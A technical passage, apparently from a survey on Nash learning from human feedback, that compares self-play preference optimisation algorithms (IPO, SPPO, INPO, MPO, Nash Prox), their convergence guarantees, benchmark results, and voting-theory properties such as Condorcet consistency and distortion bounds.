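Most algorithms after Nash-MD sample from a single policy, which avoids Nash-MD's slow sampling from a mixture of two models. They also replace the policy gradient with a squared-error loss similar to DPO's. Training usually proceeds in rounds. In each round, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a preference model compares them, and the policy trains on the results.

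### From IPO to self-play

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from 2023, looks for the policy with the highest win rate against a fixed opponent $\mu$, less a KL penalty. The opponent is normally the reference policy. The solution has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with a win rate in place of the score:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \mu)/\tau\big)$$

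Comparing two responses removes the unknown normalising constant, as it does in DPO:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} = \frac{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \mu) - \mathcal{P}(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

IPO doesn't need to know these win rates. It takes one labelled pair at a time and minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

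The target is the same for a narrow win and a clear one, but its average over many comparisons reflects how often each response wins. If 65% of people prefer A to B, the target for A over B is $+1/(2\tau)$ in 65% of the comparisons and $-1/(2\tau)$ in the other 35%, which averages to $0.15/\tau$. Averaging again over opponents drawn from $\mu$ gives each response's win rate against $\mu$.

If everyone prefers A to B, DPO's loss keeps falling as training raises the log-odds of A over B relative to the reference model. IPO's loss is lowest when that increase is $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the increase is 5, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 148.

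A best response to a fixed opponent need not be an equilibrium. In the 40–35–25 population, if the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and $\tau = 0.01$, IPO's solution gives B 84% of the time and A 16%, because B has the highest win rate against the reference. A policy that always gives A beats this solution 63% of the time.

Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the opponent changes as the policy does. Let $p$ be 1 if $y$ beats $y'$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the difference between their log-ratios to the reference. Up to a constant, the gradient of the loss is

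$$\big(\nabla \log \pi(y) - \nabla \log \pi(y')\big)\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - p + \tau h\big)$$

Tiapkin and colleagues point out that this is the gradient of self-play with two samples per prompt, where each response is the baseline for the other. Minimising a squared error on fresh pairs is therefore a way to play the penalised game.

### SPPO fits each response's win rate

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) starts from the exponential update with step size $\eta$. (It is a different algorithm from SPO, despite the shared name.) Taking logarithms gives

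$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ is a sum over every possible response. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replaced $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$ and trained the policy to minimise

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat{\mathcal{P}}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

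The estimate $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ is the response's average win rate against a few samples from the current policy. A response becomes more probable if it wins more than half the time and less probable if it wins less than half.

When $\eta$ is small, $\eta/2$ closely approximates $\log Z_t$. If a policy gives each response in the 40–35–25 population a third of the time, $\log Z_t$ at $\eta = 1$ is 0.5006, compared with the approximate value of 0.5. But Wu and colleagues used $\eta = 1{,}000$ for language models, and at that value $\log Z_t$ in the same example is 532, not 500. The exact update would then nearly eliminate A, because B's win rate is slightly higher (53.3% against 51.7%), whereas SPPO's loss would make A more probable.

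Such a large $\eta$ also sets targets that no policy can reach. A response with a 60% win rate has a target log-ratio of 100, which would require a probability above 1 unless the response's initial probability was below $e^{-100}$. In practice, the loss mainly determines whether each probability rises or falls, while the learning rate and the number of steps determine by how much.

SPPO gives each response its own target, which fixes a weakness of pairwise losses, which constrain only the gap between two responses. For example, both responses may have become less probable, with log-ratios of −1 for the winner and −2 for the loser after rescaling so that IPO's target gap is 1. IPO's loss is then zero because the gap matches its target. SPPO's targets are +½ and −½, so its loss is 4.5 and training raises both probabilities.

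Wu and colleagues prove that the average of SPPO's policies approaches the equilibrium of the original game, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The proof requires an exact fit in every round and a step size that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In their experiments, they ran three rounds with a very large fixed $\eta$ and evaluated individual policies rather than their average.

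### INPO needs only the winner of each pair

SPPO compares every response with several others to estimate its win rate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this by applying IPO's averaging argument to ordinary mirror descent. Each step of mirror descent starts from $\tilde{\pi}_t$, the same geometric mixture of the current and reference policies that Nash-MD uses. Their algorithm, INPO, minimises

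$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log \frac{\tilde{\pi}_t(y_w)}{\tilde{\pi}_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

The mixture appears only in a ratio, so its normalising constant cancels. The current and reference policies only have to score finished responses, not generate text from the mixture.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates, if both responses are sampled directly from the current policy. Their experiments did not meet this condition, because the policy generated eight responses to each prompt and a knockout tournament picked the best and the worst for training. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Choosing the best and worst gives a clearer contrast between the two responses, but the labels no longer average to the win rates in the proof.

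INPO's guarantee limits the KL divergence of the final policy from the penalised game's equilibrium to at most $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $C$ is at least 1 and grows with how far the policies can move from the reference. After three rounds at $\tau = 0.1$, this limit is at least 800, which is too large to be useful.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from 2024, also starts from the exponential update. In theory, it fits the difference between two responses' win rates with a cross-entropy loss. The practical version applies the DPO loss to new pairs in every round, so Zhang and colleagues describe it as an online form of DPO. Wu and colleagues add that its experiments included GPT-4's responses in the training data and used GPT-4 to score the rest. Any gain could therefore easily come from imitating GPT-4.

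### Making the final policy converge

SPPO's theory covers only the average policy because the exponential update drifts outwards around the cycle. One remedy is to look ahead. An extragradient method takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy:

$$\pi'_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)\big), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi'_t)\big)$$

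In the 40–35–25 population, an ordinary step from equal probabilities moved the policy slightly away from the equilibrium. An extragradient step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the KL divergence by about 1%, from 0.0690 to 0.0683, so even an algorithm that converges needs many steps when majorities are this narrow.

EGPO applies extragradient steps to the penalised game. Optimistic methods need only one new set of comparisons per step because they reuse the previous trial policy's win rates for the next trial step. ONPO (2025) is one such method, but its guarantee covers only the average policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove a stronger result for optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). After an initial phase, the current policy's distance from the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game shrinks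 by a constant factor at each step.

This proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability, which for a language model would include gibberish. The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because the equilibrium then gives that response all the probability. Even when the assumption holds, the proven rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a million responses, that cube is at most $10^{-18}$.

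Chen and colleagues tested OMWU on artificial games with 10 or 100 options. It converged faster than the other algorithms, while SPPO, ONPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization failed to converge when each round had only ten gradient steps. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to train a language model. The versions of OMWU and EGPO they tested sample uniformly from all possible responses, which Tiapkin and colleagues call impractical for language.

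Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) moves the reference policy instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and solve the game again. Starting from equal probabilities in the 40–35–25 population, with $\tau = 0.1$, this produces:

| Games solved | A | B | C | KL divergence from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
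| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.069 |
| 1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 0.038 |
| 2 | 53% | 26% | 22% | 0.022 |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 0.012 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium of 50%, 20% and 30%, but it gets closer to it. COMAL moves the reference in the same way. Since nobody can tell exactly when a language model has solved one of these games, MPO replaces the reference after a fixed number of updates.

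Tiapkin and colleagues propose Nash Prox, which keeps the KL penalty towards the original reference policy and adds a second one towards a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. The second penalty stabilises each stage of training, and the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game without the strong KL penalty that their proof for Online IPO requires.

| Algorithm | Game | Policy covered | Error after $T$ updates |
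|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Penalised, with a strong enough penalty | Last | About $1/T$ in the simplest case, $1/\sqrt{T}$ with varied prompts |
| SPPO | Original | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| INPO | Penalised | Last | $1/T$, in KL divergence |
| ONPO | Original | Average | About $1/T$ |
| EGPO | Penalised, with a penalty small enough to approximate the original | Last | About $1/T$ |
| MPO | Original | Last | About $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
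| OMWU | Original, if every response can appear in equilibrium | Last | Shrinks by a constant factor per step after an initial phase |
| Nash Prox | Penalised | Last | Same as Online IPO |

The rates for ONPO, EGPO and MPO come from Chen and colleagues' comparison. Wang and colleagues themselves prove a fast rate for each of MPO's penalised games, but for the original game they prove only that the sequence of solutions eventually converges. The rates are not directly comparable because they use different measures of error and one round of SPPO or INPO contains many gradient steps.

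### Responses the policy never tries

These guarantees mostly assume that the algorithm can evaluate any response. In practice, a policy learns only about sampled responses, so self-play may never find an excellent response that the reference policy almost never generates.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can fail in this way. They construct a game in which INPO probably stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium unless it has at least roughly $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ samples, which is about 12 at $\tau = 0.1$ but about 72 billion at $\tau = 0.01$.

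The number grows so quickly because, when $\tau$ is small, a response can dominate the equilibrium even if the reference policy almost never generates it. The construction is a worst case, and it is unknown how often real prompts resemble it.

Nan and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to find opponents that would reveal weaknesses in the learner's knowledge. Each new comparison pairs a response from this explorer with one from an earlier version of the learner. A supervised term raises the probability of the learner's recent responses, which keeps the exploration from destabilising training. They prove that ENPO removes the exponential requirement. They tested a simplified version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and report consistent gains over other RLHF and Nash methods with equal compute.

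### Results with Mistral-7B

The best-known results for these algorithms come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with its own response to the same prompt, and a statistical correction reduces the advantage of longer responses. The figures below are the resulting length-controlled win rates.

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 17.1%. They used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a third in each round. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, selected the best and the worst for training. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) later used the same set-up but added a KL penalty to SPPO's loss.

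| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| RSPO | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% |

SPPO's 28.5% win rate was a strong result for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024. But most of the gain came in the first round, when SPPO was only one point ahead of iterative DPO. That single round of training on the model's own responses, with pairs selected using PairRM, added about seven points under either loss. Even without any training, using PairRM to select the best of 16 responses raised the original model's win rate to 22.5%.

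SPPO does better than iterative DPO in the later rounds, but the size of its lead depends on who implemented DPO. After three rounds, Wu and colleagues' DPO version reached 22.3%, while one that the company Snorkel trained from the same model, with the same prompts and preference model, reached 26.4%. SPPO leads Snorkel's version by 2.1 points. With 805 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so this lead is weak evidence that SPPO's loss is better.

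Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, but its best result, 29.2%, came in the third. Their penalty improved results more than extra training did. It also made the responses more varied, with 16 answers to the same prompt sharing less wording. However, they compared several penalties and strengths on AlpacaEval itself, so the 35.4% may partly reflect choosing the best of many attempts.

The same comparison includes SimPO, an offline variant of DPO that trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. SimPO scored 32.1%, which is higher than the score after three rounds of unpenalised self-play, so a well-tuned conventional loss can apparently matter as much as the game-theoretic formulation.

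With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%, and RSPO reached 43.7%. With a small Gemma 2 model, RSPO reached 51.8%, only slightly above SPPO's 50.5%.

### Is the equilibrium responsible?

The best test of this question changes the training loss but keeps the starting model and the judge the same. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this, starting every method from the same supervised model, based on Llama-3-8B, and training it for three rounds. To judge which training pairs to use, they used either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a preference model. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark, has 500 mostly technical questions.

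| Training method | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Bradley–Terry | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| INPO | Bradley–Terry | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO's lead over iterative DPO is too large to be sampling error. On AlpacaEval, the lead was 14.1 points, but it was already 9.3 points with the Bradley–Terry judge. That judge's preferences cannot form a cycle, so the ability to handle cycles cannot explain those 9.3 points. INPO also differs from DPO in having a finite target for each pair and in measuring changes partly from the latest policy. Either difference, or better tuning, could be responsible. Removing the penalty towards the original reference lowered the result only from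 42.6% to 41.6%, so that penalty is not the main cause.

Replacing the Bradley–Terry reward model with the preference model as the judge added 5.0 points to INPO's result on AlpacaEval and 0.2 to iterative DPO's. Zhang and colleagues treat the preference model's advantage as evidence for general preferences. However, they also cite earlier tests in which it was more accurate than the reward model on RewardBench, which does not test for cyclic preferences. A more accurate judge would improve results even if nobody's preferences were cyclic.

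An ablation by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. SPPO's theory depends on each response's win rate against the current policy. The model scored 28.5% when that win rate was estimated from all five samples and 28.3% when it was estimated from only the best and the worst, so the exact win rates hardly mattered once PairRM had selected the pair.

Tiapkin and colleagues compared Online DPO, which is not designed to find the equilibrium, with two methods that are, Online IPO and Nash Prox. They trained Gemma-3-4B on pairs judged by a 2-billion-parameter model and used Gemma-3-27B to judge the results. Online DPO beat Online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons. Nash Prox beat Online DPO in 53.4% and Online IPO in 56.3%. These advantages are small, but each exceeds the 1.7-point margin of error.

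On an artificial task whose preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, however, Online DPO diverged and Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. Online DPO should also have done badly on the language data if strong cycles were common in it. Its good results there suggest that the training judge's preferences were close enough to a single ranking for DPO to work.

The evidence that a moving opponent helps is clearer. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to give safer answers, then used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. After three rounds of MPO, the trained model won 79.5% of the comparisons and lost 9.6%. A version trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1% and lost 15.7%. The rest were ties. The self-play version also updated its reference policy, so some of the gain may have come from being freer to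 move further from the starting model. Iterative DPO, which also trains on fresh responses, would have been a more informative control.

### How much depends on the judge

All these policies learned from AI judges and were then evaluated by other AI judges. If both judges share a bias, a policy can score better by exploiting it. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favours long responses, and AlpacaEval corrects for length because GPT-4 Turbo favours them too. Responses from Snorkel's DPO model averaged 2,736 characters, compared with 1,676 for the original model and 2,163 for SPPO. Without the length correction, SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model shrinks to 0.8 percentage points (31.0% against 30.2%).

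The correction does not cover other features of style. After INPO training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval, higher than the 40.5% scored by Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3 Opus. On Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4% and the INPO model 37.8%. Nash Prox has a related problem because its training and test judges both belong to Google's Gemma family.

PairRM preferred the third-round IPO model to the third-round SPPO model, which also shows that SPPO had not reached the equilibrium. GPT-4 Turbo ranked SPPO higher, with a win rate of 28.5% compared with 20.1% for IPO. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward longer responses, which would mean that the model PairRM preferred was the worse one.

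A better judge can achieve much of what a better algorithm does. When Tang and colleagues trained SPPO on Llama-3-8B with an 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model instead of PairRM, it performed about as well as RSPO with PairRM. Combining the larger judge with RSPO's penalty added only 0.44 points. The penalty probably helps mainly by keeping the policy's outputs within the range where a weak judge is still reliable.

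Gains were smaller on benchmarks with known correct answers. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, Zhang and colleagues' supervised model averaged 55.5%, iterative DPO 58.8%, SPPO 59.5% and INPO 60.0%. INPO's higher average than DPO came from the tests of following instructions and avoiding common falsehoods, while DPO was slightly better at school mathematics. Four rounds of MPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on a different set of six tests from 33.2% to 34.0%.

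### From research models to products

The experiments with SPPO, INPO, MPO and Nash Prox all used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Tencent AI Lab contributed to INPO, and the Nash Prox team included researchers from Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source tools for training language models. Neither the INPO paper nor the Nash Prox paper reports using its method in a commercial product.

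## What the equilibrium guarantees when people disagree

A company usually trains one language model for all its users. When users disagree about which response is best, the training method settles the disagreement by a fixed procedure, much like a voting rule. The benchmarks in the last section could not test how well it does this, because each used a single AI judge. We can learn more from voting theory, since RLHF and Nash learning each correspond to a voting rule that theorists have studied for decades.

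### Reward models and the Borda count

In the Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. This puts the options in the same order as their average win rates. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns from evenly sampled pairs also produces this order, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best fit, no change to a single score can reduce the loss, which requires

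$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

for every response $y$. The left side is the actual average win rate of $y$ against random responses $z$, and the right side is the model's prediction. The prediction rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. In the 40–35–25 population, both are highest for B and lowest for C.

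An option that most people rank first can lose under the Borda count. In the earlier colour example, three of the five people rank blue first, but red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

The Borda count rewards broad acceptability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* repeats the usual complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

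The proof assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes work by Ge and colleagues, who proved that such a model can fail a much weaker test if it is linear in fixed features. Even if every annotator prefers one response to another, the model may give the preferred response the lower score.

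Some teams collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label. The reward model then ranks responses by the share of their pairwise votes that they win, which is the Copeland rule. Blue wins both of its votes in the colour example, so it now gets the highest score. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, so RLHF can gain one of the main advantages of Nash learning just by changing the labels. In the 40–35–25 population, each response wins one vote and loses one, so all three get the same score and the KL-penalised policy keeps the reference policy's proportions.

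### What the equilibrium satisfies

Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a maximal lottery. Maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent, meaning they pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

Liu and colleagues, who proved the earlier theorem on scores and cycles, also show that when there are no ties, the equilibrium is Smith consistent, meaning that it never gives a response outside the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. If A, B and C form a cycle and each of them beats D, the Smith set is A, B and C. If a policy sometimes gave D, an opponent could copy it but redraw whenever D came up. The opponent would win half the time when the first policy gave A, B or C, and more than half the time when it gave D, so the first policy could not be the equilibrium.

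A response can belong to the Smith set and still have zero probability at equilibrium. In one example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle. The equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the other three.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to satisfy. It requires the choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates it in the colour example, where the choice between red and blue depends on green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version, but the ordinary version fails when there is a cycle. In the 40–35–25 population, the equilibrium gives A 50% of the time and B 20%. Without C, it would always give A, even if everyone still ranked A and B the same way. The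 equilibrium does satisfy a weaker property. If we remove a response that the policy never gives, the policy is still an equilibrium, because it still wins at least half the time against every remaining response.

Duplicates also affect the two rules differently. Suppose the training data for the 40–35–25 population contain a second copy of B. A now has two opponents that it beats 65% of the time, so its average win rate rises from 52.5% to 56.7%. B's falls from 55% to 53.3%, so the reward model now prefers A. The equilibrium still gives A 50% and C 30%, and the two copies of B share the remaining 20%.

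| Property | Reward model on evenly sampled pairs | Equilibrium without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the Condorcet winner if there is one | No | Yes |
| Gives only responses in the Smith set | No | Yes |
| Ignores irrelevant alternatives | No | Only those it never gives |
| Ignores exact duplicates | No | Yes |

Near-duplicates are more common than exact duplicates in language model data, and they can change the equilibrium no matter how similar they are. If 51% of people prefer a light rewording of A to A itself, and both do equally well against B and C, the rewording takes all of A's probability. This does little harm, since the two texts are nearly the same. For reward models, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many others that are similar. The result depends on the measure of similarity it uses.

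### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training reproduces these differences. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without instruction tuning, to choose a favourite colour. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one person at random and recording that person's choice. They trained one copy of the model with PPO and a reward model, and another with SPO, the self-play algorithm by Swamy and colleagues.

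| Population | PPO with a reward model | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One colour (green in the reported run) | Each about a third of the time |

The results match the theory in every case. But the task is about as easy as possible, with one prompt and three one-word answers. Each pair of colours appears about 680 times, whereas many preference datasets have a single judgement per pair, so the model must generalise from similar text. The test of irrelevant alternatives also used a population with a majority favourite, so it could not reveal the failure that occurs when preferences form a cycle.

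### Errors in the preference model

In practice, the game uses a learned preference model that makes mistakes. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters by replacing the win rate $t$ in the game with a function $\Psi(t)$, which can represent a deliberate design choice or a consistent error.

They prove that the game is Condorcet consistent if and only if $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every $t$ above one half and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for every $t$ below it. The sizes of the majorities can therefore be badly wrong, as long as the model knows which response in each pair has the majority and treats two identical responses as a tie. Smith consistency has a further condition, at least when $\Psi$ is continuous at one half:

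$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)$$

For a preference model, this is the antisymmetry condition described earlier. The log-odds of the win rate also meet both conditions. Using them as the payoff gives almost the same equilibrium for the 40–35–25 population, with A at 52%, B at 19% and C at 29%.

Shi and colleagues point out that several existing preference models, including the one by Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee antisymmetry. In a constructed example of what can go wrong, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three beat D 51% of the time. A preference model predicts the comparisons with D correctly, but in the others it underrates whichever response comes first by 10 percentage points. It therefore predicts 60% instead of 70% when the winner comes first, and 20% instead of 30% when the loser does.

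Every majority is still correct. But against an opponent that mixes A, B and C equally, each of those three now appears to win only (50% + 60% + 20%)/3 = 43% of the time, while D appears to win 49%. The first player gets its best guarantee by always giving D, which loses to all the other responses. Averaging the model's predictions over both orders would restore the correct 70% and remove D from the solution. Real position bias is unlikely to follow this exact pattern.

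### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Majority preferences don't show how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss in satisfaction in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average satisfaction the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that people in that population could have been twice as satisfied on average.

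In their model, each person's satisfaction with a response, $u(y)$, lies between 0 and 1. People choose with some randomness, following a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they like better, and is unrelated to the KL weight in earlier sections. At $\beta = 5$, someone whose satisfaction is 1 with one response and 0 with another chooses the first 99.3% of the time. If the gap in satisfaction is only 0.1, they choose the one they like better 62% of the time.

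The randomness helps, because it reveals how strong a preference is. If people always chose the response they liked better, however small the difference, the unavoidable distortion would grow with the number of responses. With random choices, it depends only on $\beta$. These are the bounds for unlimited data:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
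| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$, at most about $\beta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially in $\beta$, or without any bound |

The unbounded case arises when the two responses in a training pair are not drawn independently. The exact bound for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. The equilibrium policy therefore achieves at least 39% of the best possible average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues suggest $\beta \approx 4.6$ as a plausible value, on the assumption that people choose their least favourite response over their most favourite 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34.

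The proof encloses the logistic curve between straight lines. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4. The line from the middle of the curve to its height at $\beta$ is flatter, with a slope of $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$, or 0.099 at $\beta = 5$. For any person and any two responses,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(y) - u(y'))\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14\, u(y) - \ell\, u(y')\Big)$$

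The right side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and over the responses that two policies give. Let $U$ be the average satisfaction with the equilibrium policy and $U^*$ the average satisfaction with the best policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the best policy, so the left side is at least zero. At $\beta = 5$ this gives

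$$0 \le 1.25\,U - 0.493\,U^*$$

and therefore $U^*/U \le 2.53$. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues have to use the linear bounds twice, which squares the result to 6.4. The true worst case for RLHF without a KL limit lies somewhere between the two figures.

### Why no method can do better with one comparison per person

The bound of about $\beta/2$ is optimal if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose there are a hundred possible responses and $\beta = 5$. For 20% of people, response A gives a satisfaction of 1 and every other response gives 0. For the remaining 80%, A gives 0 and every other response gives 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other responses are also evenly split.

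Average satisfaction is 0.20 with A and 0.08 with any other response, a ratio of 2.5. But in the data, each response in every pair is preferred about half the time, so no method can identify from these data which of the hundred responses is A.

Asking each person for two comparisons would help, because the same person's answers are related. If each person's two choices are independent given that person's tastes, A wins both 31% of the time, while any other response wins both 25% of the time. RLHF and Nash learning cannot use this information, because they pool comparisons from different people into a single win rate for each pair.

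Gölz and colleagues prove that extra comparisons per person do not lower the bound for a large class of rules, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries. The class contains every rule that, given $m$ responses, picks a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) with probability at most $1/m$. Most people would want a voting rule to meet this condition. In the proof, a slight change to the population turns the response with the highest average satisfaction into a Condorcet loser, so respecting majorities conflicts with maximising it.

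### How a KL limit hurts RLHF

The KL limit can make RLHF choose between responses that the reward model has ranked badly. Take $\beta = 5$ and the following three responses:

| Response | Satisfaction of 97.5% of people | Satisfaction of 2.5% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |

C is the best response, but suppose the reference policy almost never gives it and the KL limit prevents training from making it common. The useful choice is then between A and B, and A would win 71% of comparisons with B.

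But if almost all the training comparisons involve C, the reward model's scores for A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. B beats C 3.1% of the time because of its small group of enthusiasts, while A beats C 3.0% of the time. The reward model therefore scores B slightly higher, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B. A would provide about 8 times as much average satisfaction. With a similar population at $\beta = 10$, the difference is a factor of more than 600. Nash learning chooses A because it uses the win rate between A and B directly.

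This failure occurs only when the training pairs differ greatly from the reference policy's outputs. Many teams draw their pairs from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. All the bounds describe the worst-case population, so they do not imply that RLHF is usually worse.

When training uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee for Nash learning compares the equilibrium only with policies that are no further from the reference policy than it is. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that, by this standard, a method that never changed the reference policy would achieve a perfect distortion of 1.

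### A 51% majority can take everything

Advocates of Nash learning also claim that it preserves the diversity of people's preferences. Liu and colleagues base this claim on a theorem that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. One direction follows from Condorcet consistency. For the other, if a policy always gives the same response and that response is not a Condorcet winner, some other response beats it, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

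The theorem also shows that the equilibrium guarantees little diversity. A mixed equilibrium must include at least three responses, because with only two, the preferred one would take all the probability. On a question with two possible answers, a 51% majority therefore decides every response. Xiao and colleagues criticised reward maximisation for the same outcome.

Liu and colleagues reply that Condorcet winners are rare. They prove that when a fixed number of labellers rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as $n$ grows. For three labellers it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and for large panels almost as fast as $1/n$. This holds even if some responses tend to rank higher than others, within fixed limits.

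The result and the theorem on the frequency of cycles share a weakness, since both depend on the noise in a small panel's votes. In the wider population, the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner, so with accurate win rates the equilibrium would put all its weight on that response.

A KL penalty preserves some variety in both Nash learning and RLHF. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and 51% of people prefer the first. With $\tau = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used, Nash learning gives the first response 78% of the time. RLHF with InstructGPT's KL weight of 0.02 gives it 88% of the time. If 60% of people prefer the first response, both methods give it more than 99.9% of the time.

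Even a mixed equilibrium does not represent groups in proportion to their size. In the 40–35–25 population, it gives C more often than B, although fewer people rank C first.

### Why changing the payoff does not help

Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could make the equilibrium match people's preferences. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the target is the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

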